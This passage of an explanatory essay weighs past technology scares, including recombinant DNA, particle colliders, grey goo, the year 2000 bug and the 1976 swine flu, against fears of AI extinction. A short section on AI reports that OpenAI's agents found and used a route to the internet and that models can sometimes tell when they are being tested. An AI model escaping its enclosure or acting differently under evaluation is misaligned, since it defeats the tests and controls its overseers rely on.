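Scientists then quickly gathered evidence on the hazards. The strain of *E. coli* used in most laboratories had lost much of its ability to survive in people after half a century there. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that inserting foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn the strain into a germ that could cause an epidemic. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at the National Institutes of Health tested a version of Berg's original worry by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. In results published in 1979, the live bacteria did not infect the mice with the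 virus, although the virus itself infects mice easily.

The National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules from January 1979 and a year later exempted most experiments with the weakened strain. The laboratories' clean safety record alone could not have justified these changes, because the laboratories had been taking precautions all along. The mouse experiments were better evidence because they tested directly for the harm people feared.

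### What Asilomar left out

The scientists at Asilomar mostly discussed whether a dangerous organism could escape from a laboratory by accident. They deliberately left out the ethics of altering human genes and the possibility of biological weapons, as Berg later acknowledged. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that the scientists had been making public policy in private. Later critics added that people who wanted to do the research had defined the problem as the one they were best qualified to solve.

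Entman's point about frames applies to the meeting, because what it left out mattered. An international ban on biological weapons came into force a month later. The Soviet Union had signed it but was secretly expanding its weapons programme, which later used genetic engineering to make germs resistant to antibiotics. Better laboratory seals could not protect people from a government that intended to spread disease.

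The organisers had only a few days, and experiments could answer their narrow question. If they had also tried to settle questions about human genetics and Soviet intentions, they might have agreed on nothing. The answer supported relaxing rules on ordinary experiments, but it did not cover the whole technology, including what a hostile laboratory might do with it.

### Particle colliders, 1999–2008

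The alarm about colliders began with an outsider, Walter Wagner, who wrote to *Scientific American* in 1999 to ask whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), then nearing completion at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Frank Wilczek, who later co-wrote the 2014 newspaper article on AI with Hawking, dismissed that possibility in his reply but mentioned another, strange matter. Newspapers took up the story, and Brookhaven appointed a panel, including Wilczek, to review the dangers before the collider started.

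*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes three disasters feared from particle colliders. A black hole might grow instead of evaporating. A clump of strange matter, which contains a type of quark that ordinary matter lacks, might convert every nucleus it touched into more strange matter. If empty space is not in its lowest energy state, a collision could also start a bubble of a different vacuum that would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

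Physicists could not test the feared collider disasters on a small, safe scale, but similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon and the stars for billions of years, many with far more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions could destroy a world, the Moon should have been destroyed long ago.

The argument needed repair because the debris from a cosmic ray hitting the Moon moves very fast and might pass through harmlessly, while two beams meeting head-on in a collider could leave debris that stays. Arnon Dar and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any strange matter from these collisions would slow down, end up in new stars and make those stars explode. The physicists used the number of exploding stars that astronomers see to put the risk from RHIC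 at less than two in a billion per year.

In 2005 Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in this kind of reasoning. People can only observe a universe in which their own planet has survived, so they would see a surviving Earth even if most planets had been destroyed. By then RHIC had been running for five years on a safety case with this gap. Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age to correct for it. If disasters were common, most observers should live on planets that formed early, before disaster struck, but the Earth formed rather late. They concluded that the risk from colliders was below one in a trillion per year.

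In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave a three-part argument that black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva would not endanger the Earth. All three parts would have to fail for the collider to be dangerous. First, several physical theories predict that small black holes evaporate at once. Second, if they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have left similar ones in the Earth without destroying it. Third, if they were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

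They did not publish a probability. Mangano once spoke of less than 10<sup>-40</sup>, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The paper objects that so small a number means little when the chance of an error in the reasoning behind it is much larger.

In March 2008, Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the LHC. The judge dismissed the case that September because the American contribution was too small to give the court jurisdiction. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, finding that the plaintiffs had not shown a credible threat of harm. The European Court of Human Rights had refused an emergency order in August 2008. None of these courts held a trial on the physics, so the decision to switch on the machine remained with the laboratory and the governments that paid for it.

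### When the safety argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues offered a formula for the problem of trusting a very small number. Let X be the catastrophe, and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". Scientists who calculate a risk give only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if their argument is right. The second half of the formula covers the chance that they have made a mistake.

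Suppose scientists put the risk at one in a billion, or 10<sup>-9</sup>. Someone else thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that their argument contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the risk is one in 10,000. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes almost exactly 10<sup>-9</sup> to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed adds 10<sup>-3</sup> × 10<sup>-4</sup>, or 10<sup>-7</sup>. The total is about one in ten million, a hundred times the stated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

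One in a thousand is a modest estimate of the chance of error. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if they all got the scrutiny that papers in leading journals do. The RHIC argument had about 30 steps, and a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each would add up to 0.3 percent. Eight years after LA-602, nuclear physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

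The weak point in the formula is P(X|not A), the risk if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it. Most mistakes in a physics paper would leave the Earth as safe as before, so the right value could be far below one in 10,000. Ord and colleagues still thought the stakes too high to rely on the LHC's latest safety report alone, and recommended independent checks and a second team to look for faults. Giddings and Mangano's layered argument already provided part of this protection, since an error in one layer would not invalidate the others.

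The formula adds less to the estimates of people who already think the risk from AI is substantial. A small chance of error hardly changes an estimate of 5 percent, and it lowers very high estimates. Roman Yampolskiy puts the risk at 99.9 percent. If there is a one in five chance that his reasoning is flawed, and the risk would then be 5 percent, the total falls to about 81 percent. Yann LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01 percent rises instead. With a one in ten chance of a flaw and the same 5 percent risk in that case, even 0.01 percent becomes about 0.5 percent. Both calculations use invented numbers for the chance of error, but they show why the formula has the most effect on the estimates of people who are nearly certain, in either direction.

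### Which of these conditions AI meets

The older fears were easier to examine for several reasons, and AI shares some of them.

| | Atmosphere | Engineered genes | Colliders | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feared event | Nitrogen fusion spreads | A laboratory germ causes an epidemic | Earth or space changes form | People permanently lose control |
| Well-tested theory | Yes | In part | Mostly | No |
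| Direct evidence | Some nuclear measurements | Tests on animals | Cosmic rays | Tests on today's models |
| Who could stop the work | One government | Funders and laboratories | Funders and laboratories | Competing companies and governments |

Of the three cases, engineered genes are the closest to AI. Researchers can test existing models, tighten precautions as the models improve, and relax rules that prove unnecessary. Anthropic based its safety levels loosely on those of biological laboratories, and the Future of Life Institute held an AI conference at Asilomar in 2017.

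The comparison with AI has limits. Biologists tested the strain that laboratories were using, which stayed much the same from year to year, but AI companies replace their models every few months, and a good result for one model is weak evidence about a far more capable successor. OpenAI's agents found a route to the internet and used it, whereas weakened bacteria could not look for a way out of the building. Models can also sometimes tell when they are being tested, a problem that biologists did not face with mice.

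A pause was also easier in 1974. The researchers were a fairly small community, many of them relied on the same public funders, and hardly anyone was making money from the technique yet. The companies that would have to pause AI development are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to get ahead of one another.

Some questions about AI can still be settled as Rowe and Martin settled theirs. Researchers can test whether a particular model helps untrained people make a pathogen, or whether a particular enclosure holds a particular agent. But they don't yet have an equivalent of the cosmic-ray record or LA-602 for judging whether a superintelligence would end human life.

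## Thinking machines, grey goo and the year 2000 bug

When scientists can't test a fear, people often judge it by earlier ones. Parents once worried about novels, radio and comic books, and newspapers called a room-sized vacuum-tube computer a brain, but nothing terrible seems to have followed. *Avoiding Irrelevance*, a preprint about psychologists' attitudes to technology, concludes that early concerns about a technology turn out to be overinflated, and then inaccurate, once most people use it. On this view, fear of extinction from AI is probably another false alarm. The strength of this argument depends on what happened in the earlier cases and on who chose them.

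### The giant brains

On 14 February 1946, the University of Pennsylvania showed reporters ENIAC, a 30-ton electronic computer its engineers had built for the US Army. The mathematician Arthur Burks pushed a button, and ENIAC added 5,000 numbers in one second. It then took 20 seconds to calculate the path of a shell that would spend 30 seconds in the air, a calculation that took people with desk calculators three days.

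In *ENIAC*, Martin (1995) examined 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles about the machine, partly adapting her 1993 study of press coverage of computers. She found that newspapers repeatedly called ENIAC a brain or a robot and described it as intelligent or infallible. One Philadelphia headline was "30-Ton Electronic Brain at U. of P. Thinks Faster than Einstein", and Time called ENIAC a "mechanical brain".

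Engineers objected. John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's inventors, explained to a high school student that a calculating machine could do arithmetic but not algebra, so a person had to work out the steps first. The British physicist Douglas Hartree wrote a sober article for *Nature*. When the London Times reported it under the headline "An Electronic Brain", he wrote to the editor to complain, but the headlines continued.

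Some scientists used the same language. A British government research department announced its computer that November as a "New Automatic Brain". *Imagining the Thinking Machine* finds the main ideas of the myth in articles that leading AI researchers wrote for *Scientific American* and *New Scientist*. According to American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, Marvin Minsky of MIT said in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation, and Herbert Simon promised that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a human could. By 1982 Minsky was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever attempted.

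Martin thinks the press shaped what people believed about computers for decades. Her 1995 article cites surveys from 1963, 1971, 1981 and 1991 in which a "significant number" of people still saw computers as awesome thinking machines, agreeing for example that there was no limit to what they could do, but it gives no percentages. The first survey came 17 years after the press conference. By then people had also seen advertisements and heard researchers' own predictions, so the survey can't isolate the effect of the headlines.

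For its *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976), Creative Computing questioned 843 people in the United States and Germany in 1975. Ninety-two percent of the adults agreed that nobody could escape the influence of computers, and a quarter of the adults thought computers were beyond the understanding of a typical person. Nearly half of all respondents thought computer predictions influenced elections, more than a third thought computers dehumanised society to some extent, and about a quarter thought they destroyed more jobs than they created. About a third of the respondents had education or experience in computing, so they probably knew more than the public did. Creative Computing found more optimism about most uses of computers than a 1971 survey had, but not about the data banks that held people's credit records.

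Fear for jobs had grown alongside talk of computers as brains. An article from Penn State describes a cartoon in which a boss tells an employee that the company doesn't pay him to think because it has an electronic brain for that. The computer industry responded to the fear with a publicity campaign and testimony to Congress.

The public image of computers far exceeded what the machines could do, since ENIAC could not think in any useful sense. But the worries in the 1975 survey about elections and credit records were not foolish. A premature fear can also become justified later. By 2026 OpenAI was claiming that its AI had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics, so a headline comparing a computer to Einstein was no longer absurd.

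### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined machines about the size of large molecules that could build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If each machine took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, one machine would double 36 times in ten hours and become 2<sup>36</sup>, or about 69 billion. In less than two days, Drexler wrote, the copies would outweigh the Earth, if they had not run out of raw material long before. He warned that such machines might escape and consume all living things, a danger he called the "gray goo problem".

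Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the idea to a wider public in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. His essay, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, also covered genetic engineering and intelligent robots, because he feared all three technologies could produce things that copied themselves. He proposed giving up the most dangerous lines of research.

The same year, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas looked for a physical limit on grey goo, as physicists had done for burning nitrogen. Machines that digested the living world would give off heat. He calculated that if they worked slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C, they would need about 20 months to finish. Faster machines would be easier to detect, but people might still be unable to stop them. Freitas also had to assume how much energy the machines would use, since nobody had built one.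 The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued that Drexler's machines were impossible, because fingers made of atoms would be too fat and too sticky to put other atoms in place. Drexler replied that his machines didn't need such fingers.

Meanwhile, companies were already selling products that contained nanoparticles, including some sunscreens. Particles this small have far more surface for their weight than larger grains, so they can react differently in the body, and they can also reach places that larger grains can't. In January 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, called for a moratorium on new nanomaterials, partly because there were no safety standards for them.

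That April, British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about nanotechnology, and wrote about grey goo. More than a year later, in July 2004, he replied in the Independent on Sunday that he had never used the expression and that robots devouring the planet belonged in science fiction. He asked for caution about more immediate risks.

Later that month, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published a report on nanotechnology that the British government had requested. They saw no sign that anyone knew how to make the kind of self-copying machine people feared, and concentrated on particles. They recommended that laboratories and factories treat manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes as if they were hazardous until more was known, and that regulators treat them as new chemicals.

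Drexler had also retreated by then. In a 2004 paper, he and Chris Phoenix explained that a molecular factory would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves. He told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo", but he still thought somebody might one day build a runaway replicator on purpose.

The particles deserved the attention. In 2008 researchers injected long carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice and saw damage like that caused by asbestos fibres. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of nanotube as possibly causing cancer in people. IISD (2013) notes that a 2013 European Environment Agency report on warnings and precaution included case studies of nanotechnology and leaded petrol.

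Grey goo clearly displaced the particles in some headlines, but it is much less clear that it did so in government. Ministers commissioned the report within about two months of the stories about Prince Charles, so the publicity may even have helped to get the particles investigated. The scare had not reached most of the public either, since only 29 percent of British adults in a survey for the report had heard of nanotechnology.

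### The year 2000 bug

The year 2000 bug was a much more ordinary problem. Programmers had often stored years as two digits to save expensive memory. A program calculating the age of someone born in 1965 would get 34 in 1999 (99 − 65) but −65 in 2000 (00 − 65). Similar errors could affect interest payments, expiry dates and anything else that depended on comparing two dates.

Engineers could test for the fault by setting a computer's clock forward. They could then fix it by storing years as four digits or by windowing, a cheaper method in which a program might read 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. Finding every affected program was the hard part, because large organisations often had millions of lines of old code. A repaired system could also still receive bad dates from an unrepaired one.

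Gartner, a technology research firm, made a widely quoted estimate that repairs would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide. The US Commerce Department put the American cost at around $100 billion. These figures are rough, partly because many organisations also replaced old computers that they would have replaced soon anyway.

When the date arrived, planes kept flying and the lights stayed on, but there were some failures. Around 10,000 card machines in British shops stopped working a few days before the new year because they were already processing dates in 2000. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women for months and gave 154 of them incorrect assessments of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

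Critics concluded that the danger had been exaggerated, or even that consultants had invented it to sell their services. Their best evidence was that Italy, Russia and other countries that had prepared much less than the United States or Britain did not have many more problems. The Australian economist John Quiggin made this argument and added that small businesses that had done little to prepare also had few problems. If most of the repairs had been essential, those who hadn't prepared should have had obvious problems.

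Defenders of the spending replied that those countries relied less on computers, especially on old custom-built systems. Many used software that American and European companies had already repaired, so they benefited without paying for the work. Staff could also fix some failures quickly without reporting them. The US Senate committee on the problem called its final report *Crisis Averted*.

The bug was real, since engineers found date errors in their own tests and some of the errors caused harm. It is harder to know how bad things would have become if organisations had repaired only their most important systems and dealt with the rest as they failed. The experience of countries that prepared little suggests that this would have worked in many places, but it is weaker evidence about an American bank with forty years of its own software. Predictions of failing power grids and food shortages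 probably went much too far, but a bank could sensibly spend money on repairs without believing them.

### The preparedness paradox

The dispute over the bug is an example of the preparedness paradox, in which a warning that prompts successful prevention later looks like a false alarm. People know that money was spent and no disaster followed, but they can't observe what would have happened without the spending.

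Bad forecasters can also use the paradox as an excuse, by saying that their warning prevented the disaster they predicted. To tell a false alarm from a prevented disaster, researchers need to find people who faced the same danger and took no precautions, and in 1976 there were many of them.

In January 1976, a new strain of influenza infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. The strain resembled the virus that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, describe how President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole American population against this "swine flu". Scientists gave the virus to six volunteers in England, and only four developed symptoms, all minor. The campaign continued, and about 40 million Americans received the vaccine. By mid-December, health officials had reports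 of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The syndrome was considerably more common among vaccinated people than among others, and the government suspended the programme.

Swine flu did not return anywhere that winter, even where nobody had been vaccinated. American preparations can't explain that, so the alarm was false. Still, Hansen and Tickner don't think Ford's decision was obviously wrong given the evidence he had. A prediction can be reasonable and still fail, just as buying insurance isn't a mistake if the house never burns down.

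AI companies are already taking precautions, so if no catastrophe happens, people will have the same argument. Those who warned of catastrophe will credit the precautions, and sceptics will say there was never any danger. For smaller dangers, such as agents that break into other companies' systems, researchers could compare careful developers with careless ones. They couldn't do this for extinction, because if a careless developer caused it, the careful ones would die too.

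### Radio, comics and moral panic

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime stories on the radio and in films. She compared their habit to an alcoholic's drinking. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) opens with this study because people have since written much the same about television, video games and smartphones. Similar complaints go back at least to the "reading mania" of the eighteenth century.

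She describes a cycle with four stages. People become worried about a new technology, often because it spreads at the same time as a troubling social change. Politicians gain attention by taking up the worry, but leave scientists to find the answer. The scientists have little theory to build on, so they start again with crude questions, such as whether the technology harms children in general, and only later ask which children and which uses. Before they finish, a newer technology draws attention away and the cycle restarts.

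Orben's first stage draws on the idea of moral panic, which the sociologist Stanley Cohen set out in 1972. In a moral panic, people come to see a group, event or thing as a threat to society's values. Newspapers stereotype it, and editors, politicians and religious leaders condemn it and propose remedies, until the subject fades. Researchers usually use the term for alarm they judge out of proportion to the threat. Calling an alarm a moral panic therefore doesn't show that it is exaggerated, because someone has to establish that first.

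Fear of AI only partly fits the description of a moral panic. Prominent people have proposed remedies, and reporters have used stock images such as the Terminator. But Orben notes that moral panics usually concern people with little power, such as children or immigrants, while the critics think themselves immune. Those who warn of extinction expect to die too, and some of them build the systems. Worry about teenagers who confide in chatbots fits the description much better.

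Researchers who tested some of the older fears found little support for them. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and his work helped bring in laws restricting them, but aggression among young people remained a problem. A major 1961 study did not find that television made children more aggressive. Yet Orben says that in none of her cases did evidence calm people's concerns, which moved to the next technology instead. People stopped worrying about radio without finding out whether Preston had been partly right. Orben's history is therefore good evidence that people repeat the same kinds of fears, but weaker evidence that those fears are always wrong.

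It also doesn't support waiting. Orben discusses David Collingridge's argument about controlling technology. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Orben thinks decisions about new technologies may therefore always be something of a gamble.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

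People often judge warnings by the silliest examples, which is like judging all new drugs by the ones that failed. Hansen and Tickner instead searched systematically for cases in which critics of regulation claimed that governments had acted against a health or environmental danger that turned out not to exist. They found 88 and checked each against scientific reviews.

Four cases met both of the study's criteria for a false alarm: a government had taken regulatory action, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the suspected risk wasn't there.

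| Hansen and Tickner's category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Asbestos in schools |
| Evidence still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Action against one risk created another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms were warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American officials' long reluctance to allow food irradiation, and their decision in 1971 to have farmers plant extra maize to offset losses from a disease that did much less damage than expected. Such mistakes can be hard to avoid. Saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, and nobody could have known then that the mechanism apparently doesn't matter in people.

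The review is strong evidence that past warnings were not all foolish. Critics had chosen these 88 as examples of needless alarm, yet nearly a third were about real dangers, including damage to the ozone layer. Hansen and Tickner suspect that manufacturers contributed to the confusion, since some had recruited scientists to deny that their products did harm. Bode thinks AI companies profit from warnings, but companies can also profit from calling a warning false.

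Four out of 88 is still not a fair measure of how often public fear is mistaken. The definition of a false alarm requires regulation, so it excludes the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, which led British parents to leave children unvaccinated. If we leave out the 32 undecided cases, the four false alarms make up 7 percent of the remaining 56. Counting all 11 alarms without regulation as mistaken would raise the share to 27 percent. That is too high, because one of the 11 was the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. The true share is probably between 7 and 27 percent, even among cases that critics had picked out as false.

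Other researchers would also sort some cases differently. Hansen and Tickner class the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although food regulators generally consider it safe. They conclude that false alarms are rare compared with dangers that governments ignored, but they didn't count the ignored dangers in the same way. All 88 cases are about health or the environment, and none is about anything like a machine that people can't control.

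### Which scares people remember

Collections of amusing old fears usually leave out the warnings that proved right. Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases don't include leaded petrol, because nobody mocks the people who worried about it. Asbestos appears twice, but only because critics had listed the alarms over asbestos in schools and hair dryers as unfounded.

Selective examples can also make every warning look wise. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's series on early warnings, from 2001, contained only dangers that people had recognised too late. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none that they thought suitable. The second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), includes Hansen and Tickner's review to fill that gap, but returns to real dangers in the next chapter, on lead in petrol. A reader of these books could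 conclude that people should have listened to nearly every warning, which is as unsafe as concluding from Orben's examples that they should have ignored them.

Even a fair list of past scares would not show that AI is safe. If 19 out of 20 were false and nothing else distinguished AI from them, the warning about AI would still have a 5 percent chance of being right, the same as the median answer in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The calculation doesn't support the survey's figure, because the dangers that proved real, such as asbestos, killed many people without threatening the species. The result also depends on whether AI is grouped with comic books, asbestos or grey goo, and people will tend to choose the group that suits the answer they already have.

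Only survivors can look back on warnings of extinction, a difficulty that Tegmark and Bostrom also found in the safety case for colliders. Survivors would find that every warning had failed, whether the danger had been tiny or they had been lucky. The record is more informative about smaller disasters, which leave survivors. No new technology has yet killed a tenth of humanity, which is some reason to doubt that the next one will. That reason is weaker if the next one differs from all the others by acting on its own, which is what worries people.

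The questions these cases raise are more useful than a count of how many proved false. Engineers understood the year 2000 bug exactly and could test for it, while Drexler had only an outline of a machine that nobody knew how to build.

| Fear | Mechanism known? | Testable in advance? | Reversible? | Precautions taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers as thinking brains | Yes, to engineers | Yes | Largely, at first | Little beyond publicity campaigns | ENIAC couldn't think; some worries about jobs and data were reasonable |
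| Grey goo | In outline only | Only by calculation | No | Hardly any | Nobody has built such a machine |
| Toxic nanoparticles | In part | Yes, on animals | Not always, once inhaled | Some safety rules and research | Some nanotubes harmed animals |
| Year 2000 bug | Yes | Yes, by changing the clock | Mostly | Very expensive repairs | Scattered failures; need for all the repairs disputed |
| Radio and comic books | No | Only slowly | Mostly | Restrictions on comics | Worry moved to newer media |
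| Swine flu in 1976 | Yes | In part | No, for those who died | 40 million vaccinations | No epidemic; vaccine linked to nerve disease |
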